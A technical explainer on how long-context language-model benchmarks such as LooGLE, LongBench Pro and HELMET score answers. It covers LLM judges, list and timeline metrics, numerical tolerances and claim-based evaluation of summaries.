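A judge may favour outputs that resemble its own. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues found self-preference in machine translation, but the models had also written the tests, so grading was probably only part of the cause. A judge has less room for such a preference when comparing a name with a reference than when rating style.

LooGLE doesn't establish whether a judge favours models related to it. Its judge and the leading models all came from OpenAI, but those models led the open models by so much that favouritism is unlikely to explain the ranking. It can also be hard to notice that a judge is related to the models it scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues labelled answers with Nemotron-Super, which derives from Llama, and some of those answers came from Llama models.

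A second judge from an unrelated company is a useful check, but two judges can share the same bias. A better test is to have people mark the answers, then compare the share of wrong answers the judge accepts from its own model family with the share it accepts from other models. The wrong answers in both groups should be of similar kinds, because a judge is more likely to accept a near miss than nonsense, whichever model wrote it.

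Xu and colleagues combined three judges by majority vote, but the group rarely did better than its best member. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement, was barely above 0.2 even on the task where the judges agreed most.

### Wrong reference answers

Some reference answers are wrong. A judge that follows a wrong reference rejects correct outputs and accepts incorrect ones that repeat the mistake. A judge that relies on its training may accept the correct output, but it may also reject a correct reference that conflicts with that training. Rejecting correct references is an especially serious problem for novels with altered names and for recent documents, where the text should take priority over the judge's training.

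Alizadeh and colleagues tell their judge not to argue for any answer other than the reference. This makes scores easier to interpret because errors in the references then have a predictable effect. Li and colleagues give no such instruction. A tester can check a judge's behavior by replacing some references with plausible wrong ones and counting how often the judge follows them. For example, if the wrong reference is "Carvajal Ferrer", a judge that follows it would reject the answer "Fernando Chueca Goitia".

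The best remedy is to keep grading separate from checking the reference. The judge compares each output with the reference and may flag a reference that looks wrong, but the flag doesn't change the score. People then check the flagged item against the document, and if they correct the reference, the tester regrades every model's answer to that item.

### Changing the judge

A new judge can change a benchmark's scores even if the outputs stay the same. Suppose a model answers 21% of calculation questions correctly. A judge with the error rates estimated from LooGLE would mark 29% as correct. A judge with half that false-accept rate would mark about 24% as correct, and a reader who didn't know the judge had changed might conclude that the model had got worse.

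A newer or more capable model isn't always a better judge. On LongJudgeBench without references or scoring guides, GPT-5.2 averaged 45.9%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, averaged 54.3%. Some of the difference may come from failed verdicts, because Chen and colleagues counted a verdict as incorrect if the prompt did not fit the judge's context window or the judge refused for safety reasons.

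Testers should use a fixed, dated version of the judge instead of a name that always points to the latest version. Li and colleagues used the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's models by default. Companies eventually withdraw old versions, so testers also need to store the outputs of the models they test. They can then grade the old and new models' outputs with the new judge, and check which judge is more accurate on a human-marked sample.

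### BERT-as-a-Judge, a smaller trained grader

Judging doesn't require a large general-purpose model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained BERT-as-a-Judge, a model with 210 million parameters, on about a million examples, each consisting of a question, an output, a reference answer and a label. It returns the probability that the output is correct rather than writing text, and the program normally accepts the output if that probability is above 0.5. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and grading one answer takes about 200 milliseconds on an Apple M1 processor. At that speed, grading one model's answers to LooGLE's 3,052 non-cloze questions would take about ten minutes.

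The table compares it with two general-purpose judges on questions about short passages. Accuracy means agreement with the labels from Nemotron-Super.

| Dataset | In its training data | BERT-as-a-Judge | Gemma-3 12B | Qwen-3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Yes | 90.8% | 89.6% | 86.3% |
| SQuAD-v2 | Yes | 89.3% | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| CoQA | No | 88.2% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| DROP | No | 88.2% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

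BERT-as-a-Judge leads on the datasets it was trained on, while Gemma leads on the other two. The comparison also favours BERT-as-a-Judge because Nemotron-Super labelled both its training examples and the test answers. BERT-as-a-Judge could learn Nemotron-Super's labelling patterns, including its mistakes, and get credit for repeating them. People agreed with nearly all the labels they checked, so these mistakes are probably rare overall, but they could be more common on some datasets.

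The grader still matches models more than fifty times its size, which makes it a good option for running a benchmark often. It needs the question as well as the two answers. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues left the question out of the training and test examples, accuracy on these datasets fell from 89.2% to 84.2%. They trained and tested the grader mainly on English questions with clearly right or wrong answers, so it is not yet a replacement for a judge that scores summaries.

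They also tried to save computation by using the grader only when a program could not find the "Final answer:" marker. This reached 75.2%, compared with 73.0% for the program alone, because most errors came from wording rather than missing markers. Accepting only exact matches automatically, as Ho and colleagues recommend, is a safer way to save computation.

### Validating a judge on a human-marked sample

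1. Fix the judge's version, prompt, temperature and rule for reading its verdict. Decide in advance how accurate it must be, and on which types of question.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs from each model and question type. If some groups are small, sample them more heavily and weight the results to match the full benchmark.
3. Have two people mark each output independently, without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. They should use the same rules as the judge for partial answers, rounding and additional details. A third person settles disagreements, with the document at hand.
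4. Calculate kappa between the two people first. If they often disagree, the questions or rules need work before anyone can assess the judge. In LFQA-E, even expert annotators had a kappa of only about 0.65.
5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the settled marks. For each model and question type, report the number of outputs, false accepts, false rejects and kappa. Count refusals and unreadable verdicts separately.
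6. Add planted cases that the random sample may miss, such as correct paraphrases, padded wrong answers, near-miss numbers and wrong references. Keep them out of the estimated error rates, because they are not typical outputs.
7. If the judge passes, run it on all the outputs and subtract its net error for each model. With error rates like those for LooGLE's calculations, 100 marked answers per model would leave a margin of about ±6 points on the correction, and 500 would leave about ±3.
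8. If the tester changes the prompt after seeing the errors, use a fresh sample for the final estimate. Repeat the check when the judge changes or a new model writes in a noticeably different style.

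## Scoring answers that draw on evidence across the whole document

LooGLE's 1,101 long-dependency questions fall into four types. Li and colleagues used the same True/False judge for all of them, but each type causes different scoring problems.

| Type | Questions | Example | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 406 | Which event was the turning point for Barcelona's expansion in the 19th century? | The demolition of the walls and the gift of the Citadel fortress to the city |
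| Gathering facts, often into a list | 380 | What were some of Picardo's architectural projects? | The Paradores hotels, the Juan March foundation and the riding arena |
| Timelines | 215 | Put four of Picardo's restorations in order | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| Calculations | 100 | How much did Barcelona's population grow from the end of the 19th century to 1970? | 1,345,142 |

### Lists

The article on Picardo describes more projects than the three in the reference answer, including a hotel restoration at Guadalupe, the Casa de la Inquisición in Pedraza and a planned castle conversion at Puebla de Alcocer. A judge could easily reject a list of these other three. (A generous judge might accept them, because all three were for the Paradores chain.)

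In LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues give partial credit for most lists. They divide the answer into parts and calculate F1 over the parts instead of over words:

F1 = 2 × matching parts / (parts in the output + parts in the reference)

The next table applies this to four true answers to the Picardo question. "All or nothing" means the output must contain the same parts as the reference.

| Output | All or nothing | F1 over parts |
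|---|---|---|
| The three projects in the reference | 1 | 1 |
| Paradores and the Juan March foundation | 0 | 0.80 |
| The three in the reference, plus Guadalupe and Pedraza | 0 | 0.75 |
| Guadalupe, Pedraza and Puebla de Alcocer | 0 | 0 |

F1 is fairer to the second and third outputs, but it ranks the fuller answer below the shorter one and still gives the last output a zero. The problem is the question and its reference. A better question would ask for three projects. Its reference would list every project in the article, and the score would be the fraction of the three that appear on that list.

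Partial credit reduces the penalty when a reference answer is slightly incomplete. If the correct answer has four parts and the reference lists only three, an answer with all four scores 0 under all-or-nothing scoring and 0.86 under F1.

Chen and colleagues also make the parts easy to compare. Their questions ask for closed lists, such as all the misspelled words in a file, and often for labels such as "Part 12", so a program can match them exactly. LooGLE's lists are free text, so matching them takes judgment. One question asks how a film character called Guy tries to improve his life. The reference answer has seven numbered parts, including "Introspection" and "Change yourself", which overlap. GPT-4's answer mentions about eight efforts. A strict grader might match three of them (the therapy, standing up to his father and renovating a house), for an F1 of 0.40, while a lenient grader might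 match six, for 0.80.

The choice between the two methods affects many answers. Li and colleagues sorted failed answers by cause and found that, on questions that gather facts, 31% of the failures had the right evidence along with irrelevant material, and 28% lacked some of the evidence. Many of these answers would get partial credit under F1. The shares for all causes of failure on this type of question add up to 110%, so some answers probably had two causes.

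A high partial-credit score can also hide how rarely a model gets everything right. On LongBench Pro's hardest group of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50.8 points out of 100, but it gave a completely correct answer in at least one of three attempts on only 10.7% of the questions. The gap is wide partly because Chen and colleagues put a question in this group only if at most one of five leading models had answered it correctly. The second figure is more relevant to someone who needs a complete list of conflicts between two contracts.

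### Calculations

In the Barcelona question, "about 1.35 million" differs from the reference answer by 4,858, or 0.36%. If the article rounded its figure of 400,000 to the nearest 10,000, the true growth could be anywhere from 1,340,142 to 1,350,142, which includes 1.35 million. The answer is as accurate as the article allows, so it should get full marks, but exact match would give it zero.

A numerical tolerance settles such cases in advance:

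relative error = |output − reference| / |reference|

In LooGLE v2, He and colleagues accept a relative error of up to 5%. For the Barcelona question, that would allow any answer from about 1.28 to 1.41 million. It would still reject two likely mistakes. A model that used the 1950 population would answer 880,179, which is 35% too low, and one that skipped the subtraction would answer 1,745,142, which is 30% too high.

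The tolerance has to suit the quantity. Another LooGLE question is about how many times a character visited a house. The answer is three, and a 5% tolerance rightly rejects two or four. But for the year 1970, the same tolerance would accept answers up to 98 years off, so dates need an exact match.

He and colleagues support their 5% limit with a count of errors on finance questions. Across ten models, 874 outputs were within 5% of the reference and only 28 were between 5% and 10% away, so raising the limit to 10% would change little. The count does not show whether 5% is too generous, because it groups all outputs within 5% together.

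One of their questions shows how a wrong method could pass. It asks for Eli Lilly's 2020 quick ratio, which is current assets minus inventory, divided by current liabilities. The correct answer is 1.08. A model that did not subtract inventory would get 1.40 and fail. For a company whose inventory was less than 5% of its other current assets, the same mistake would give an answer within the limit. Testers can reduce this risk by choosing cases where common mistakes change the result a lot, or by also checking the numbers the model took from the document.

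### Timelines

A True/False judge gives the same score to a timeline with two neighbouring events swapped as to one that is completely backwards, so Li and colleagues also used four measures of how far an output is from the correct order. Let *a*ᵢ be the event number in position *i* of the reference, *b*ᵢ the number in the same position of the output, and *n* the number of events.

- The mean squared deviation is the sum of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² over all positions, divided by *n*.
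- The mean absolute deviation is the sum of |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| over all positions, divided by *n*.
- The swap count is the smallest number of swaps, each exchanging two events, that turns one sequence into the other.
- The swap distance is the smallest total cost of such swaps, where exchanging the events in positions *i* and *j* costs |*i* − *j*|.

All four are zero for a perfect answer and rise as the answer gets worse. Chen and colleagues use pairwise accuracy, which rises as the answer gets better:

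pairwise accuracy = pairs of events in the right order / [*n*(*n* − 1)/2]

Kendall's τ is twice this figure minus 1. The table scores four answers to the Picardo timeline, whose stored order is 1, 3, 2, 4.

| Output | Squared deviation | Absolute deviation | Swap count | Swap distance | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 of 6 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 6 |
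| 3, 2, 4, 1 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 3 | 3 | 3 of 6 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 of 6 |

The number of swaps needed to correct an output can be a misleading score. If the correct order is 1, 3, 2, 4, the output 4, 3, 2, 1 gets the same score as 1, 2, 3, 4, although five of its six pairs are in the wrong order. It needs only one swap because the middle two events are in the right places. The output 3, 2, 4, 1 needs three swaps, although its only mistake is to put the earliest event last.

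The two deviations have a different fault. The formulas, as Li and colleagues print them, subtract event numbers, which depend on the order in which the question lists the events. In one LooGLE sample, the correct order is 2, 1, 3 and the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 gave the exact reverse, 3, 1, 2. Its squared deviation is only 0.67, because the first and last events have neighbouring numbers, 2 and 3. If the formula compared each event's position in the two sequences, the deviation would be 2.67, the highest possible for three events.

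Pairwise accuracy avoids both faults, but its scores need a baseline. A random order gets half the pairs right on average. In the Picardo example, a model that repeated the events in the question's order, which is also the order in which the article mentions the projects, would get 5 of 6 pairs right (83%) without working out any dates. Chen and colleagues report average scores above 80 on sequencing and 57.7 on grouping and counting tasks. Part of that gap may come from the measure, since guessing scores far lower on most of the other tasks. Testers should publish the score for copying the question's order, along with the share of timelines that are entirely right.

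### Timelines in the wrong format

Before calculating the deviations, Li and colleagues separated "non-standard" outputs, which were empty, had the wrong length or contained extra elements. They state that such outputs get the worst score, and they also report the deviation for well-formed outputs alone. The table gives the squared deviations reported in *LooGLE*, where lower is better. The last column is a calculation of what the stated rule should give, using LongLLaMa's overall figure as the worst score because all its outputs were non-standard.

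| System | Non-standard | Well-formed only | Overall, as published | Overall, by the stated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 32,000-token window | 52.8% | 1.21 | 1.04 | 2.87 |
| GPT-4, 8,000-token window | 49.3% | 1.43 | 1.24 | 2.87 |
| LlamaIndex (retrieval) | 39.7% | 1.95 | 1.55 | 2.91 |
| GPT-3.5, 16,000-token window | 77.2% | 1.05 | 3.58 | 3.61 |
| LongLLaMa-3B | 100% | 0.00 | 4.36 | 4.36 |

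Scoring only well-formed outputs favors models that rarely produce them. GPT-3.5 scores better than both versions of GPT-4, but its score covers only about 49 of 215 timelines, which may well have been the easier ones. LongLLaMa's perfect 0.00 should be a blank entry, because the model had no well-formed outputs to average.

The overall figures for the first three systems do not fit the stated rule. Adding the worst possible scores for non-standard outputs cannot improve an average on the same questions, yet the average deviation for the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 falls from 1.21 to 1.04 when those outputs are included. That would require the non-standard outputs to have an average deviation of about 0.89, which is better than that of the well-formed ones. Someone may have repaired these outputs by hand before scoring them, but the paper does not mention it.

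The calculated figures are rough, because the worst score depends on the number of events in each timeline. They still suggest that the published ranking of the first three systems depends on how Li and colleagues treated badly formatted answers. Under the stated rule, the three would have almost the same score. A tester using pairwise accuracy could avoid the confusion by giving unreadable outputs zero and reporting what share of outputs were unreadable.

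### Comprehension and reasoning

The answers to these questions are not stated in the text. For the question about Barcelona, the model is supposed to compare several developments and decide which mattered most. The article calls the demolition of the walls an event that "completely changed the physiognomy of the city".

The output "the demolition of the city walls" matches half the reference, but it is arguably a complete answer, because the question asks for one event and the reference names two. Questions like this also come close to asking for an opinion. Another asks for the turning point of a film script, and the reference is "Sasha's election as mayor". Careful readers could disagree about that, despite LooGLE's rule that answers should be objective.

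Even when an answer clearly matches the reference, the model may not have used the evidence. The history of Barcelona might have been in its training data, or it might have picked up one striking sentence without comparing anything. Some questions are also easy to guess. One is whether the magazine Reader's Digest and the journalist Alexander Cockburn agreed about the mujahideen, and the reference answer is just "No". GPT-3.5 answered no and added a sentence on what each had argued. The judge could not check that sentence without the article, so it might have accepted the output even if GPT-3.5 had invented the explanation.

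LooGLE's annotators marked the passages that support each answer, but the judge does not receive them. A tester could use them by numbering the document's paragraphs, asking the model to cite the ones it relied on, and computing F1 between the cited and marked paragraphs. If the annotators marked three paragraphs and the model cited two of them plus an irrelevant one, its F1 would be 0.67.

LongBench Pro has a similar task, in which the model receives a sentence from a summary and must list the parts of the document that support it. Models averaged 63.5 on this task and below 55 on question answering. Chen and colleagues conclude that models are better at tracing a given statement to its source than at working out an answer from the evidence. The tasks use different measures and questions, so the size of the gap is not very meaningful.

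Scoring the answer and its citations together would catch a lucky "No" from a model that could not find the relevant passages. It has limits too. A model can find supporting passages after it has settled on an answer, and an annotator may have marked only one of several sufficient sets. (Removing the evidence and asking again is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on it.)

### LooGLE's results and two warnings

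The results below are out of date, since the OpenAI models are from 2023 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus is from early 2024. Li and colleagues found that models did best on comprehension and gathering facts, and worse on timelines and calculations. In a separate test graded by people, they told LlamaIndex, chosen as a representative system, to think step by step. Accuracy rose from 17% to 38% on timelines and from 16% to 27% on calculations, but barely changed on comprehension and gathering facts.

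Claude 3 Opus had the highest ROUGE-L score on long-dependency questions, 36.56, compared with 24.04 for the next best system. Yet the judge model accepted only 20.71% of its answers, less than half the share it accepted from the 32,000-token version of GPT-4. Claude's low BLEU-1 and METEOR scores are consistent with very short answers that matched some references closely and left out much of others, but this explanation is a guess, and Li and colleagues do not report separate human marks for Claude. Neither its ROUGE-L score nor the judge's acceptance rate is a safe basis for ranking it.

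The other warning is that the 2023 preprint and the 2024 ACL paper give the 32,000-token version of GPT-4 the same overall score, 54.09, but different scores for the four question types.

| Question type | 2023 preprint | 2024 ACL version |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 61.26 | 44.20 |
| Gathering facts | 43.60 | 33.26 |
| Timelines | 64.43 | 26.43 |
| Calculations | 37.36 | 22.30 |
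| Average, weighted by number of questions | 53.6 | 35.0 |
| Published overall score | 54.09 | 54.09 |

The overall score of 54.09 is higher than every 2024 type score, so it cannot be their average. It nearly matches the weighted average from 2023. The most likely explanation is that Li and colleagues revised the type scores and left the overall score unchanged. The 2024 type scores also fit the text better. Both versions describe timelines as a weakness, but in the preprint's figures timelines are GPT-4's highest-scoring type.

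The same problem affects the other systems and changes their ranking. GPT-3.5 leads the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 by 45.0 to 42.1 in the published overall scores, but trails it by 25.4 to 27.4 in the weighted 2024 type scores. Comparisons that use LooGLE's overall scores for long-dependency questions, including those earlier in this account, are therefore less certain than their reported precision implies.

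### What LooGLE v2 changed

LooGLE v2 (He et al., NeurIPS 2025) has ten tasks in four fields. It lists the first LooGLE among benchmarks that rely on "noisy human annotations", and replaces the earlier benchmark's hand-written answers with ones that a program takes from existing records.

| Field | Tasks | Source of the reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Fill in a masked citation to a statute; fill in a masked citation to an earlier case | The citations in the original court document |
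| Finance | Calculate a measure; find a trend; compare companies | Figures from annual reports filed with the US regulator |
| Games | Work out the surroundings, the players' behaviour and the rules | Game logs |
| Code | Trace calls between functions; list the files changed between two versions | An automatically built map of the calls; the project's change history |

These tasks avoid several of the problems above. The list of changed files is complete by definition, so a model cannot lose points for naming a true item that an annotator missed. Calculation questions specify the formula and the number of decimal places. The tasks don't involve reordering a timeline, but a trend question can require the model to find the pair of years in which Costco's capital spending changed most. Most of the reasoning questions have fixed answer options.

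He and colleagues score the list of changed files by Jaccard similarity, the number of files in both lists divided by the number in either. Suppose three files changed and a model names two of them plus a wrong one. The lists share two of four files, so Jaccard is 0.5, while F1 would be 0.67. On a single question, the two measures always rank outputs the same way, since Jaccard equals F1 / (2 − F1). But their averages are not comparable, so a Jaccard score from LooGLE v2 will look worse than an F1 score from LongBench Pro for answers of the same quality.

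Automatic labels still need checking. One game question asks for the location of an obstacle. In the log, a traveller at [30, 33] tries to move left and stays put, and the reference answer is [30, 32]. This is correct only if moving left lowers the second number, although the log template labels the coordinates x and y. A model can infer the convention from other moves, but one that treats x as the horizontal axis would answer [29, 33].

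The best of the ten models in the main comparison, GPT-4.1 from early 2025, scored 59.2% overall. It got 90% on calculating a financial measure, 48% on trends and 33% on tracing function calls, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Some scores were far below chance, such as the 1.2% that QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, got on questions about game rules, although it got 71% on financial calculations. Fixed options make answers easier to grade, but He and colleagues limited every output to 512 tokens, so QwQ-32B probably often ran out of space before giving an answer.

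## Scoring summaries

Two good summaries of the same novel may cover different events and have almost no sentences in common, so neither exact match nor a numerical tolerance can be used to score them. Most benchmarks still compare the output with a single reference summary for each document.

### Where the reference summaries come from

In LooGLE, Li and colleagues use each paper's own abstract as the reference summary. Researchers know what is in their papers, but they also write abstracts to attract readers, and often leave out the weaknesses. A model that reports an important limitation missing from the abstract will then seem to have added something irrelevant.

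The sample abstract that Li and colleagues print also has about a dozen pairs of words run together, such as "tostudy" and "thecase", probably because a program deleted the line breaks. If the stored reference has the same fault, even a perfect copy of the real abstract would score only about 0.86 on ROUGE-L. The fault should lower all models' scores about equally.

HELMET has two summary tasks, and Yen and colleagues tested models on 100 documents from each. Multi-LexSum consists of court documents from American civil rights cases, typically about 90,000 tokens per case, with summaries by legal experts. The other task uses novels from ∞Bench, typically about 154,000 tokens long, with the characters' names replaced.

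LongBench Pro has 120 summary items. One requires a summary of several chapters of a novel in at most 100 words, and another requires an account of a single episode. Chen and colleagues store three references for each item. If these began as model drafts, as the benchmark's other reference answers did, they may be more alike than summaries written by three people would be.

A reference is only one of many good summaries. Multi-LexSum, for example, has both a long and a short expert summary of the same case. The long one would appear to contain many unsupported statements if a tester scored it against the short one, and the short one would look incomplete if scored against the long one.

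### ROUGE-L hardly separates strong and weak models

Yen and colleagues scored the same summaries with ROUGE-L and with their own claim-based F1, explained in the next part. The table gives results for inputs of 128,000 tokens. All the models are from 2024, so the scores don't describe current models.

| Model | Legal, ROUGE-L | Legal, claim-based | Novels, ROUGE-L | Novels, claim-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
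| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.1 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o, August version | 23.8 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.6 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7 | 38.8 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 3.1 |

On the legal summaries, GPT-4o leads Llama-3.2-1B, a very small open model, by 1.8 points on ROUGE-L and 38.4 points on claim-based F1. ROUGE-L even puts the small model ahead of Claude on both tasks. (An appendix table, which doesn't state the input length, gives claim-based scores of 56.1 for GPT-4o and 20.3 for the small model on the legal task. The exact gap is therefore uncertain, but it is large either way.)

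Much of the overlap comes from words that any summary of a lawsuit would contain, such as "the", "of", "court" and "plaintiffs". A long text can contain many of these in the right order by chance. Asked to summarise a novel, a Mistral model repeated a sentence about the study of grammar hundreds of times. Each repetition could add another matching "the" or "of", and the output scored 12.3, not far below Claude's average of 14.5.

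Varying the input length gives better evidence against ROUGE-L because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the models. A model given 8,000 tokens receives only the opening of a novel, so it can't describe the ending. When the input grew from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's claim-based score on novels rose from 13.6 to 32.9, but its ROUGE-L score rose only from 15.9 to 17.0.

ROUGE-L does better on LooGLE, where it ranks the eight original systems in the same order as GPT-4's grades. But three of the eight scored below 6, so they produced very little that resembled an abstract. ROUGE-L is useful for separating failed outputs from summaries, and much less useful when every model writes fluent text on the right subject.

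### Claim-based F1, step by step

Yen and colleagues' method breaks the comparison into small decisions, all made by GPT-4o:

1. Split the reference summary into key points, or claims. The tester does this once and stores the list, so every model faces the same claims.
2. Count how many of the claims the output supports. The share is the recall, *R*.
3. Count how many sentences of the output the reference supports. The share is the precision, *P*.
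4. Calculate F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).
5. Rate the output's fluency as 0 or 1 and multiply F1 by it. An incoherent or repetitive output therefore scores zero.

Suppose the reference contains 10 claims and the output supports 6 of them, so *R* is 0.60. The output has 8 sentences and the reference supports 4 of them, so *P* is 0.50. F1 is then 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 / 1.10, or 0.55. If the output is fluent, the final score is 0.55.

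For the legal cases, step 2 takes its claims from the short expert summary, while step 3 uses the long one. So a model only has to cover the essentials, and it can add anything that appears in the long summary without losing points. The novels have no second summary.

Recall counts claims but precision counts sentences, so a model can score higher by merging unsupported sentences. In the example, merging the four unsupported sentences into one would raise precision to 4/5 and F1 to 0.69 without changing the content. Splitting the output into claims as well would prevent this, but every new output would then have to be split.

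### How well the judge agrees with people

To validate the judge, Yen and colleagues took ten summaries from each task, written by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B, and checked five key points for each summary. They did a similar check for precision. These are the values of Cohen's kappa:

| Task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Legal cases | 0.83 | 0.72 |

These are good results, well above the 0.57 calculated earlier for LooGLE's judge on long-dependency questions. But each recall figure is based on only 50 decisions. If about half the key points were present, the 0.76 would be consistent with a true kappa from about 0.6 to above 0.9. Both models are also fairly capable, so the sample provides little evidence of how the judge scores weak summaries.

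A larger gap is that the check covers the judge's individual decisions, not the final score. Even if the judge is right about every claim, readers might still prefer the summary with the lower F1, for example because it explains why events happened. Testing this would require people to rank whole summaries, and Yen and colleagues report no such comparison.

Most disagreements were about claims that the output only partly supported. For example, a key point might name a judge or a government department that the output leaves out. GPT-4o usually accepted these partial matches, while people were stricter.

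### True statements that the reference omits

The precision prompt includes a worked example about a 2020 lawsuit over curfews in Los Angeles and San Bernardino. In one of the output's four sentences, the plaintiffs argue that the curfews were not narrowly tailored and came without enough notice. The example answer marks this sentence as unsupported because neither argument appears in the expert summary. The plaintiffs may well have made both arguments, but the judge can't check because it isn't given the court documents.

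In the matching recall example, the output covers 4 of 7 key points and 3 of its 4 sentences are supported, so F1 is 0.65. If the judge accepted the disputed sentence, F1 would be 0.73. A model can thus lose 8 points for one accurate sentence about something the expert left out.

The prompt also makes the judge too lenient. It tells the judge to accept a sentence even if the reference doesn't mention some minor details, such as dates, names and the titles of laws. This is fair to a model that adds a correct filing date, but a model that invents the date gets the same credit, even though an invented date could be a serious error in a legal summary.

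### Different ways of splitting claims

One of the seven key points in the curfew example is that the complaint alleged violations of free speech, free assembly, free movement and due process. The output mentions the first three but not due process. The model answer counts the point as covered, so recall is 4/7 (0.57). A strict judge would mark it as not covered, and recall would be 3/7 (0.43). If the splitter had divided the point into four claims, one for each alleged violation, recall would be 6/10 (0.60).

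Yen and colleagues checked 105 claims that GPT-4o extracted from 25 legal summaries. They found no false claims and only one summary whose claims may have left out a key point, which shows that GPT-4o's claims are faithful to the references. The check doesn't show whether a second run or another model would divide the references into the same claims. Storing the list of claims keeps scores comparable within one benchmark, but two testers who each make their own list can't safely compare their scores.

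Every claim also has the same weight, so the filing date of a lawsuit can count as much as its outcome. One alternative is to decide which points are important before looking at any particular summary. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) includes a checklist for legal case summaries, developed with a legal researcher. *Gavel* (2026) adapts it into 26 items in nine groups, including the filing date, the parties, the type of counsel and the laws at issue. A checklist removes most of the arbitrariness of splitting text into claims, but each kind of document needs its own. Checklists suit lawsuits, which all have parties and a cause of action, far better than novels.

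### Errors shared with the reference

Suppose the expert summary states that a court dismissed a case, when the plaintiffs actually withdrew it. On this point, a model that makes the same mistake scores better on both recall and precision than a model that gets it right. Such errors do occur. For example, some of the books in NarrativeQA came with the wrong summary.

Claim-based F1 has no defence against this, because it only ever compares a summary with another summary. Finding the error requires the original document.

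### Checking a summary against the document

Many metrics for checking facts against a source can only take in short texts. A common solution is to search for evidence sentence by sentence. For each sentence *s* of the summary, a program finds the *K* most similar sentences in the document by comparing their vectors, and adds a few neighbouring sentences to each. It then applies a metric *M* to *s* and each of the resulting passages *d*₁ to *d*_K and keeps the best result:

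score(*s*) = max over *k* of *M*(*s*, *d*ₖ)

The summary's score is the average over its sentences.

This works when one passage contains all the evidence. But a summary of LooGLE's Barcelona article might include the sentence "The population grew from 400,000 at the end of the 19th century to 1,745,142 in 1970." The two figures are more than 7,000 words apart in the article, so no passage of a few sentences supports the whole statement, and the metric may give it a low score even though it is correct. Summaries of long documents should contain many sentences like this, which combine facts from distant parts of the text.

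*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tested six of these metrics on science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and questions about computer science papers. GPT-4o changed each summary in seven ways that should leave its facts intact, such as paraphrasing it, replacing words with synonyms or rewriting statements as equivalent negations. A reliable metric should give nearly the same score before and after each change.

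Scores from all six metrics changed to some degree. BARTScore, which measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, fell after nearly every kind of edit to the legal summaries. UniEval failed on equivalent negations in all three fields. Scores from MiniCheck, a model trained to check single sentences, were much steadier, but it also had trouble with negations, especially in legal texts. Mujahid and colleagues also found that the metrics were less reliable on sentences that resembled many parts of the document. Adding more text around each passage helped in some fields but did not solve the problem.

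Some of these changes may be legitimate. One of the seven edits inserts a sentence copied from the source, which a good metric should score as fully supported, so the average rises even if the metric works perfectly. The tests measure stability rather than the ability to catch errors, since a metric that gave every summary 0.7 would pass them all. They are good evidence that small differences in these scores mean little, but they don't show how many false statements the metrics miss.

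By 2026 a judge model with a million-token window could read the whole document instead. For 100 novels cut to 128,000 tokens, the judge would read about 13 million tokens per tested model, or about 100 million if it reread the novel for each of eight sentences. Besides the cost, the judge would need the same skill that the benchmark tests. When Xu and colleagues tested judges with source texts, the judges did poorly on longer responses.

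Checking facts against the source also leaves out half of the task. A summary of Picardo's career that lists only his birthplace and schools could be perfectly accurate and nearly useless. *LongSumEval* (2026) therefore uses two scores. For coverage, a model writes important questions about the document, and the score is the share that the summary can answer:

coverage = answerable questions / all questions from the document

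To measure consistency, a model writes questions and answers from the summary, then answers the same questions from the document. The program scores the similarity of each pair of answers, sets any score at or below a threshold to zero, and averages the results. If four pairs score 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, consistency is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0) / 4, or 0.60.

Scoring a summary with model-generated questions removes the need for a reference summary, but it brings back the problems of scoring short answers. *LongSumEval* compares answers by exact or partial match, shared words or vectors, so two answers with the same meaning can still get a low score. The model's questions also determine what counts as important, which the expert who writes a reference summary would otherwise decide.

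For most benchmarks, combining the two kinds of check is probably best. The reference determines what a summary should cover, and the judge consults the document only for sentences that the reference doesn't support. In the earlier example, the judge would check four sentences this way. If three are true, precision rises from 4/8 to 7/8 and F1 from 0.55 to 0.71. True but trivial sentences would no longer lower the score, so the task needs a length limit. Testers should also check a sample of the sentences that the reference does support, to catch errors that the summary shares with the reference.

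### LooGLE's single grade

Li and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each summary with the paper's abstract and give one grade from 0 to 100 covering completeness, consistency, fluency and grammar. The prompt doesn't specify how to weight each quality or what a grade of 80, for example, means. A polished summary that omits the paper's main result could get the same grade as a clumsy one that includes it.

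Among the leading results, GPT-3.5 scored 86.84, the 8,000-token version of GPT-4 scored 85.42, and the 32,000-token version, which could read the most of each paper, scored 82.84. The 32,000-token version may have left out more of the abstract's content or written less smoothly, but a single grade for all four qualities doesn't show which. Separate scores for each quality would have shown this with the same number of calls to the judge.

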